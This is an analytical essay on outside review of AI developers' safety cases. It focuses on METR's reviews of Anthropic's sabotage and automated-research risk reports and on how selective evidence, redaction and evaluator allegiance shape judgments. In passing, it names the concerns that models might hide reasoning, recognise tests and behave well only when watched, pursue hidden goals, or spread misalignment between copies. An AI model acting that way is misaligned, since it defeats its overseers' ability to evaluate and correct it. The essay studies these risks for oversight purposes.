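Defenders of safety cases reply that an explicit argument is easier to attack. A critic can do little with a bare claim that a system is safe, but if the developer writes that it is safe because of A, B and C, the critic can look for a flaw in B and ask what would follow if B were false. Haddon-Cave had seen the method fail badly but still wanted to keep it, in shorter documents renamed "risk cases".

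METR's March 2026 review partly supports the defenders. Anthropic's earlier report had assumed that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. METR noticed that Anthropic had since dropped this assumption, and pointed out that part of the argument would be much weaker without it. METR could catch this because Anthropic had once written the assumption down. An explicit argument is less help in finding a hazard that nobody has listed, which was Leveson's main worry.

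### Three reviews, October 2025 to May 2026

In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) put the risk of sabotage by its deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible". It argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and some test data. METR also wrote a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed to interview only one, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

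In its first reply to the checklist, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for what it writes there may learn to hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

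METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals, or recognise a test, without writing anything about it. It also thought Anthropic had not explained how complex an act of sabotage would have to be. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

In March 2026, METR reviewed the equivalent report on Opus 4.6. It again saw the unredacted text and an internal critique, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In one answer, Anthropic said that a test of how well the model could carry out hidden tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated its ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

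METR's two major objections were that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do. METR also challenged the scope of Anthropic's overall assessment, which covered only the use of the model inside the company. Misalignment could spread between copies in use outside and then enter the company, a threat that METR said "seems assumed away without being reasoned about". It rated this a minor issue, and dropped it from a second version of the review after Anthropic revised the report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. In its summary, METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

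The next review, in May 2026, covered Anthropic's claim that there was very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

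METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how a developer's framing can affect the evidence before any outsider sees it. Anthropic began its survey of 16 employees by telling them that it was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", and METR thought this wording might anchor people towards understating the model's abilities. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance that the model met the threshold at 30%, which is far from very low, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

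Three survey participants first answered that the model was likely to meet the threshold within three months, and two that it already did. Anthropic contacted those five but not the eleven whose answers implied less risk. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it noted that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than in a survey.

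One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the threshold was not met, and told METR that they had been "clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. One answer in sixteen hardly changes what such a small survey can show, but the error counted a missing answer as support for the claim. METR removed the criticism from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, and recommended that readers use the original version of the review.

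METR (2026) agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field of research since its release.

This may well have been the most accurate answer METR could give. Shlegeris describes a choice between giving a best guess and marking a developer down for failing to supply evidence. But under a best-guess policy, a developer whose system looks bad does better by disclosing little. METR kept its verdict on the evidence separate from its verdict on the risk, which is a reasonable compromise, but a reader who remembers only the verdict on the risk will think Anthropic's case succeeded. METR also based its answer partly on months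 of public use, which nobody could have relied on when Anthropic released the model.

### The August 2026 report and the factor of 2

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report, with very different access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a risk whose rating Anthropic had raised from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The reviewers called their October review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore object when a claim did not follow from the evidence cited for it, but would have had difficulty noticing evidence that Anthropic had left out. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic gave a METR team access close to an employee's, a change announced in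 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

For the section on automated research, METR saw a private version of the report and much other internal data. By then, Anthropic's threshold no longer required full automation. According to the summary of the July 2026 policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes AI capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than, for example, from more computing power.

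In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

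Anthropic's sentence fairly reported its central estimate. But "not yet by a factor of 2" is as true of 1.1 as of 1.97, and the public could not tell which was closer. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is also far too small to measure. A few months later, the main analysis of benchmark scores in METR's separate assessment put the speed-up at a factor of about 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Even an Anthropic indicator ten times as precise could not distinguish 1.97 from 2.

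The threshold creates the misleading impression. Asking whether the speed-up has reached 2 turns a very uncertain estimate of about 2 into a "no". If Anthropic had asked how large the speed-up was, its natural answer would have been close to the one METR proposed.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement came closest of all METR's disagreements with Anthropic to contradicting a headline claim, and it depended on documents the public could not see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so most of the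 support for METR's own estimate was not public either.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that it had relied on expectations about future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Nobody outside the two organizations can tell how far METR influenced this change, or how far Anthropic had influenced METR. Anthropic had already written in an earlier version of the filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and METR had been talking to Anthropic's researchers since August.

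### Independence or the developer's frame

METR's criticisms are good evidence of independence, because a reviewer who mainly wanted to please the developer would have written something much gentler. METR exposed a miscounted survey answer, got Anthropic to correct a claim about training, and told the public that a central piece of evidence was inadequate. It did much of this while Anthropic could veto publication. For the March and May reviews, Anthropic also let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

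But METR also accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. Its criticisms were mostly about how well Anthropic had supported a step in its argument. Anthropic could often answer them by adding evidence or changing a phrase, and METR then removed the issue. METR described the changes to its March review, which removed two significant issues and six minor ones, as "mostly subtractive". Review should work this way if the developer's conclusion is right, but if it is wrong, the same process gives the developer a better argument for it and leaves the reviewer with fewer objections in its written review.

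In May, METR rejected the developer's argument but kept the conclusion that the risk was "very low". It may have put its own evidence ahead of the developer's, as an independent expert should. Or it may have started from the developer's conclusion and looked for another way to support it. Its stated reasons fit both readings, because an evaluator that had drifted towards the developer's answer would also cite the tests and the uneventful months since release.

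The four agreements alone settle little about whether the developer's framing affected METR, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose all four of Anthropic's ratings were correct, and that a reviewer unaffected by the framing would agree with each of them 95% of the time and an affected reviewer 99% of the time. Four agreements would then be (0.99 ÷ 0.95)<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.18, times as likely from the affected reviewer. Someone who started at even odds that METR was affected should move only to 54%. If the ratings were wrong, and an unaffected reviewer would agree 30% of the time and an affected one 80%, the ratio would be (0.8 ÷ 0.3)<sup>4</sup>, or about 51, and the same person should move to 98%. Both calculations treat the four reviews as independent, which probably overstates the evidence, since one organisation wrote them all and two concern the same model.

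Choosing between these calculations requires already knowing whether Anthropic's ratings were correct, which is what the reviews were meant to establish. Later events don't help much, because although no catastrophe has followed from these models, that was the most likely outcome whether the risk was 1% or 0.01%.

METR's Frontier Risk Report offers only an imperfect comparison. METR set the question itself, Anthropic took part, and the assessment period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, overlapped with METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. But METR was answering a different question about four companies with different evidence, and some of its staff had already read Anthropic's argument. In a better test, reviewers would see Anthropic's evidence and rate the risk before anyone told them it was very low.

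## How selection and redaction of evidence change a judgment

Reviewers who rate a risk before they hear the developer's conclusion still rely on evidence the developer supplied. Some of what the developer knows may never reach them, and their judgment can then go wrong without their noticing. The developer may also show reviewers evidence but redact it before publication. The reviewers' judgment may then be sound, but readers can't check it against that evidence.

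### Five passes from ten tests

In this invented example, a safe system passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.6, and the tests are independent. An evaluator who starts at even odds sees a system pass all five of its tests. A safe system would do this with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59, and an unsafe one with probability 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.08. The result favours "safe" by about 7.6 to 1, so the evaluator should be 88% sure the system is safe.

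Now suppose the developer ran ten tests and showed the evaluator only five passes. Everything the evaluator sees is true and looks the same as before. But the evaluator should now consider the chance that a system passes at least five tests out of ten, which is over 99.9% for a safe system and about 83% for an unsafe one. The ratio drops to about 1.2 to 1, so the evaluator should be only 55% sure that the system is safe.

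Even 55% may be too high, because it is correct only if the developer would show exactly five passes however many it had, perhaps because the report had room for five. A developer with eight passes would more likely show all eight. If the evaluator is certain that the developer has shown every pass, the other five tests must have been failures. Each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. With five of each, the odds are about 135 to 1 against safety.

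| What the evaluator assumes on seeing five passes | Odds that the system is safe | Belief in safety |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran five tests | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| It ran five or ten, with equal probability | 1.7 to 1 | 64% |
| It ran ten and would show five passes if it had at least five | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| It ran ten and has shown every pass | 1 to 135 | 0.7% |

An evaluator in the second row would gain more confidence from learning that there were only five tests than from seeing three more passes. So it is worth asking how many tests the developer ran, though the answer may not be simple. Engineers try out a model informally, abandon runs when something breaks, and repeat tests with different settings. They may have good reasons to discard a result, and an honest developer may not know the total. Real tests are also seldom independent, and five passes on nearly identical tasks may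 provide little more evidence than one.

### When silence should count as bad news

Knowing that a developer is hiding something sometimes lets an evaluator infer what it is. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) developed the theory of this inference for sellers who know more than buyers about their products.

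Suppose each AI developer has a safety score from 1 to 5, all equally common, which it can prove or withhold but cannot fake. If evaluators assumed that silent developers had the average score of 3, developers with a 4 or 5 would publish theirs. Evaluators would then infer that silent developers had scores from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so developers with a 3 would publish too. That would leave the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so developers with a 2 would also publish. Only developers with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and evaluators would know that a silent developer had a 1. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked perfectly, laws requiring developers to disclose their results would be unnecessary.

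Unravelling, in which developers disclose even poor results because evaluators would assume worse from silence, depends on several conditions that often fail in AI. The evaluator has to know that the developer has a result to disclose, but outsiders often don't know which tests a developer has run. Disclosure must also not harm the developer. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that when disclosure harms a firm, for example by helping its competitors, the firm keeps back moderately good news along with the bad. An evaluator then can't easily tell whether a silent developer has bad results or is only protecting secrets. Finally, the evaluator has to know what impression the developer wants to give. A developer that wants to look safe and one that wants to look powerful will hide different results, and some developers want to look both safe and powerful.

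People may fail to draw the right inference even when all these conditions hold. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more when the guess was more accurate, and the sender earned more when the guess was higher.

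Senders reported high numbers and often kept quiet about low ones. Receivers took silence to mean a low number, but not as low as it really was, so their guesses were too high on average. Senders predicted this reaction fairly accurately, which means they stayed silent because it benefited them. Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

The receivers had an easier task than AI evaluators do. They knew that the sender had a number, what values it could take, and which way the sender wanted them to guess. AI evaluators are more experienced and can ask follow-up questions, which the receivers could not. But evaluators seldom find out later what a developer left out, and that kind of feedback made the receivers more sceptical.

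### Measured selection in medicine

To measure the effect of selection, researchers need the complete evidence as well as the selected part. Both are available in medicine because companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial results, including those that never appear in a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Erick Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's conclusions about 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to the journal articles.

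The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published three of those as negative or questionable, published 11 in a way that made the result look positive, and did not publish the other 22. A doctor who read every article would have seen 94% of the published trials presented as positive, while the FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive.

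Turner and colleagues found that antidepressants looked about a third more effective in journal articles than in the FDA's data on all the trials, with average effect sizes of 0.41 and 0.31. The FDA's data on the published trials alone gave an average of 0.37. The unpublished trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and the way the articles presented their results accounts for the remaining 0.04. By analogy, an AI evaluator who saw every test, but only in the developer's summaries, would remove a little over half of the exaggeration.

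Every drug still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so selection did not make useless drugs look useful. The study does not show who was responsible for the selection. Companies and researchers may not have submitted articles about disappointing trials, or journals may have rejected them.

Nobody holds an equivalent set of files for AI, so a similar comparison is impossible for now. Whole evaluations could disappear as the 22 trials did, since Anthropic could have withdrawn from METR's 2025 pilot review without the public finding out.

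### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The closest measurement in AI concerns the quality of models rather than their danger. Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data covering two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model in private and withhold the disappointing scores. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

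The highest of many scores is usually too high, even when each score is fair. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top version will score about 20 points above its true level on average. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that a company could gain about 100 points by choosing the best of ten versions.

LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, disputed this, saying that the simulation was flawed, that the site listed only models the public could use, and that a company which submitted more versions than a rival was not treating the rival unfairly. LMArena has a point about the simulation, because the versions differ in quality as well as luck. A company that tests ten versions and releases the best one has given its users a better model. If new votes after the release replace the old ones, the part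 of the score due to luck should also disappear.

That defence works only if the company releases the version it tested, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one customers could get. The test can also lose its value if companies learn too much about it. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, and in one experiment the researchers raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% by training it on more such data. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competing developer that began the study after noticing that the site showed its model less often than others. Their interest in the result is a reason to check the simulation carefully, but LMArena did not deny that private testing took place.

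The same reasoning applies to tests of danger. A developer that tests ten versions of a model and releases the one that looks safest has probably reduced the risk, but its choice has also favored lucky results. An outside evaluator who sees only those results will somewhat underestimate the danger. Retesting the chosen version would correct this, but the evaluator has to know that there were ten versions or retest routinely.

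### What METR saw inside Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR saw evidence that the public did not. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

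METR concluded that the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks had likely about doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. Brinsa points out that the team was not unanimous. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

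The main evidence METR could publish was the benchmark analysis that gave a factor of 1.9, which used an index that combines many benchmark scores into one. The range of 1.5 to 2.8 around that figure covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about how hard the benchmarks are gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. This could mean that the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

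METR had based its judgment on much more than this index. Its agreement with Anthropic allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, and allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

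METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more Anthropic gets from the same computing power), or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report, says the redactions also cover METR's reasons for believing that AI accounts for most of the continuing speed-up.

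The table at least lets readers see which parts of the argument are missing, but other omissions are harder to spot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions that the company asked METR to comment on. But the risk report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave them out. METR (2026) did describe the redactions in its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

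Even in the November assessment, METR did not see everything. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The public knows about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

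### How redaction changes what readers believe

Readers who cannot see the evidence have to treat the evaluator's verdict as evidence instead. In another invented example, an evaluator announces that a claim is true. One reader thinks the evaluator would announce this 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. A second reader accepts the 90% figure but suspects that the evaluator would endorse a false claim 60% of the time. If both start from even odds, the first reader should become 75% sure that the claim is true, and the second only 60% sure. They could settle some of their disagreement by discussing the evidence if both could see it, but without it they can argue only about how far to trust the evaluator.

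Redaction matters more than usual in METR's case because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. An outside scientist who saw it might have preferred a different interpretation, or sided with the members of METR's team who disagreed with the main conclusion.

Redaction also changes which evidence gets attention, because weak evidence can remain public if it isn't sensitive. METR was able to publish the results of informal polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji to vote on how much faster AI made them. The average answer was about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra gave the polls more weight. She calculated that doubling overall progress would require AI to multiply researchers' labour by 4 to 9, and perhaps by 10 after several months of faster progress,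 and noted that this lined up "surprisingly well" with the polls. She called her figure very uncertain. Her calculation squares a speed-up of 2 to 3, so a modest error in that estimate has a large effect on the result, and most of the evidence that could narrow the estimate is secret.

Caveats get lost more easily when readers have little else to go on. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) has a one-sentence summary that leaves out both "likely" and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, labels the range from 1.3 to 3 as a confidence interval, although METR had said only that such figures would not surprise it. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

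METR's hidden evidence seems to have supported its conclusion that progress had sped up a great deal, and Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion. In the antidepressant trials, by contrast, the missing results mostly counted against the drugs. It would therefore be wrong to read these redactions as the theory of unravelling suggests. A company that mainly wanted to hide the acceleration would have had more reason to contest METR's conclusion than the details. Whatever their purpose, the redactions probably made an alarming finding less convincing to sceptics. They could still conceal something worse than the published conclusion, such as a forecast, but that is less likely because METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk.

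### The dispute over publishing the evidence

Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Cotra argued that outside investigators should make as much of their evidence public as they can. In her view, readers will generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but should not have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions.

She gives three reasons. Developers learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published work, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster progress, could take part in setting standards. And if evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, others can tell which are competent, and developers will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

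Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face had an appendix on methods, but METR did not share its prompts or code. She thought that a careful reader could still interpret the events about as well as she could. Nobody could say the same of the November assessment. Cotra still called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She has worked with the people who wrote the assessment and has better grounds than most for trusting them, but she had hoped that readers would not need to rely on such trust.

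Anthropic's case for confidentiality is strongest against the first of Cotra's reasons. Competitors can become safer by copying a developer's published monitoring methods. But if the developer also publishes which bottlenecks slow its research and how it gets around them, competitors can copy that too, and everyone moves faster. People who fear rapid AI progress should therefore want some of this information to stay secret. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made roughly this argument on X but admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

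The same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. In a letter to a House of Commons committee, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, described the material as "highly commercially sensitive" and liable to accelerate other developers. When commercial and safety motives both favor redaction, an outsider cannot tell whether a particular redaction serves safety. Some of the missing evidence, such as a description of how Anthropic overcame a bottleneck, would presumably help competitors a lot. A single figure for the rate of algorithmic progress would help them much less, and readers could learn a good deal from it about whether METR was right.

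Developers may also grant access only if they can keep some material secret. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the assessment. That seems reasonable for a voluntary arrangement, since METR saw data that no outsider could have demanded and the public got an independent conclusion it would not otherwise have had. The argument would be much weaker if the law required access, because the developer could no longer refuse to take part. Such disputes are likely to recur, since Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September to embed.

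A few outsiders can also be shown evidence that is withheld from the public. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report and backs a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. In Britain, Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the Commons committee for business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White refused on 4 December. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

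Byrne replied the same day. He accepted there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His request avoids Anthropic's main objection, since sharing the material with a committee that kept it secret would not speed up any other developer. Granting it would meet only part of Cotra's case. Members of Parliament could judge whether the evidence supports METR's conclusion, probably with expert help, but other scientists could not, and the public would have to trust the committee's judgment as well as METR's.

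## How being hired or paid by one side changes expert findings

Even an evaluator who sees all the evidence may read it differently depending on who hired them. Courts have long worried about this because each side in a trial usually brings its own expert. But real trials can't show whether being hired by one side changes an expert's findings. If the prosecution's psychologists rate offenders as more dangerous than the defence's psychologists do, the lawyers may have chosen experts who already leaned their way. To detect an allegiance effect, an expert's shift toward the side that hired them, researchers have to assign experts to sides at random.

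### The same files for two clients

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ran an experiment with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists who did not know they were taking part in one. The experts received two days of free training on two standard tests for assessing sex offenders, and in return came back a few weeks later to score case files for what they believed was a large legal review. Each first met a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. All the experts then scored the same offenders from the same records.

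The lawyer talked for only 15 minutes, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, whose reporter interviewed the researchers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes his remarks as slightly biased but realistic. As a defence lawyer, for example, he might say his office tried to help courts understand that not every sex offender poses a high risk. He also hinted at more paid work in future. Each expert received $400, whichever side they thought was paying. Only four people guessed the review was fake.

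On one of the tests, the PCL-R, the expert judges personality traits such as lack of remorse, and the total is scored out of 40. The other, the Static-99R, is based mostly on facts such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. In all three main cases, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports effect sizes of 0.55 to 0.85 for the PCL-R and 0.14 to 0.42 for the Static-99R, where the differences were not statistically significant. The side experts thought they worked for seems to have affected their scores more on the test that required more judgment.

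The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, since a court would hear one from each side. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Marcus Boccaccini, one of the researchers, told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. This comparison probably overstates the effect of allegiance. An average gap of three points and an effect size of about 0.7 imply a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. If scores follow a bell curve with that spread, opposing experts should show the six-point gap in about 31% of pairs, close to the observed 29%. But two experts on the same side would also differ by that much, in a given direction, about 16% of the time. Roughly half of the 29% may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between experts.

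The experiment had no group working for a neutral client such as a court, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. It also can't separate the effects of the lawyer's slanted remarks, feeling part of a team, and hoping for more work. Because both groups received the same fee, it measured the effect of having a particular client rather than the effect of being paid.

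The researchers acknowledged in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that some of the experts showed no bias. But nobody could have predicted which experts would be biased, because the scores did not vary with experience, specialty or attitudes to sex offenders. The experts were also poor at spotting bias in themselves. After the researchers sent them the results, public-sector experts thought private practitioners would be most vulnerable, and older experts suspected younger ones.

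### When experts choose their side

Allegiance has more opportunity to affect findings in real cases, where experts may work with a lawyer for months and see different information from the other side's expert. In an earlier study of 23 Texas trials, summarised by Short, Murrie and colleagues found an effect size of 1.03 on the PCL-R. That is larger than in the experiment, but the lawyers had chosen their experts, so selection could explain some of the difference.

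Experts also choose who they work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists which side they would work for in a death penalty case. Of these, 140 would work for any side, 42 refused all such work, and 18 would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not the prosecution. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Average support for the death penalty, on a scale from 1 to 9, was 3.3 among those willing to work for any side, 2.7 among those who refused all such work, and 2.0 among those who ruled out only the prosecution. So even before a prosecutor approached anyone, the psychologists available to the prosecution supported the death penalty more than the profession as a whole.

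Something similar could easily happen in AI. A researcher who thinks nobody should build advanced AI is less likely to sign a confidentiality agreement with a company that does, so the public may hear from an unrepresentative group of evaluators even if none of them is biased.

### Weaker and mixed results

Later experiments have mostly used students or online volunteers, who know they are only playing an expert. In three experiments by Sauerland and colleagues (2020), students read a file about alleged child sexual abuse. Some also received a defence letter stressing weaknesses in the child's statement, and others received a prosecution letter stressing its strengths. The students with the defence letter found the allegations less reliable in all three, with an effect size of 0.47.

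In *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements*, Arbiyah and colleagues (2023) used the same file and very similar letters with 205 students and found practically no difference. They suggest that participants working online may not have cared enough about the case. Nearly half of the people who started dropped out. The researchers also excluded many others who could not say which side had hired them, and an allegiance effect presumably depends on remembering that.

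For *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany who knew how to assess witnesses' credibility. Each participant learned that the defence, a lawyer for the alleged victim, or the court had retained them, and then read the same ambiguous file. They rated the chance that the allegations were true and listed the evidence that had most influenced them.

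The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but that is weak evidence that allegiance had no effect. People working for the alleged victim's lawyer gave an average of about 27%, and people working for the defence gave 20%. The standardized effect size is about 0.4, close to what Sauerland and colleagues found. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), and the researchers could not recruit as many qualified people as they had planned.

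The evidence that participants listed did differ. On a scale from −1 (all of it favours the defence) to +1 (all of it favours the alleged victim), people retained by the defence scored 0.19 lower than people retained by the victim's lawyer, a difference that was only just statistically significant. If the difference is real, a reader who compared only the final ratings could miss some of the influence of being retained by one side. Likewise, a reviewer of an AI system might agree with colleagues that the risk is "low" but consider different facts important, and a developer or regulator might act on those facts.

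People retained by the defence also found the case easier than people retained by the court, by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Otzipka and Volbert suggest this is because the court's letter set out both sides, while the defence's letter gave only one. This is a problem for anyone who judges a briefing by how much it helped, because a one-sided briefing may feel more helpful by hiding the difficulties.

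Half the participants also used a structured method designed for intelligence analysts. They listed the evidence in a table, marked whether each item fitted each of three explanations, and were told to favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method did not significantly affect the ratings or the evidence people chose. In Short's own small experiment with 38 people, explaining an expert witness's duty to be impartial did not reduce the effect either.

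| Experiment | Participants | How they learned who had hired them | Effect size on the main judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murrie and colleagues | 108 professionals who thought the work was real | Meeting with a lawyer | 0.55 to 0.85 (PCL-R); 0.14 to 0.42 (Static-99R) |
| Sauerland and colleagues | Students | Letter | 0.47 |
| Arbiyah and colleagues | 205 students | Letter | About 0 |
| Otzipka and Volbert | 159 psychologists and students | Letter and account of a phone call | About 0.4, not significant |

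The professionals in the first experiment showed the largest effect, though they had the most training and experience. They also had a face-to-face meeting, a real fee and reason to think the client might hire them again. AI evaluators have more in common with them than with students reading a letter online, so the first experiment is probably the better guide, even though nobody has repeated it with professionals on the same scale.

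### Industry-funded drug trials

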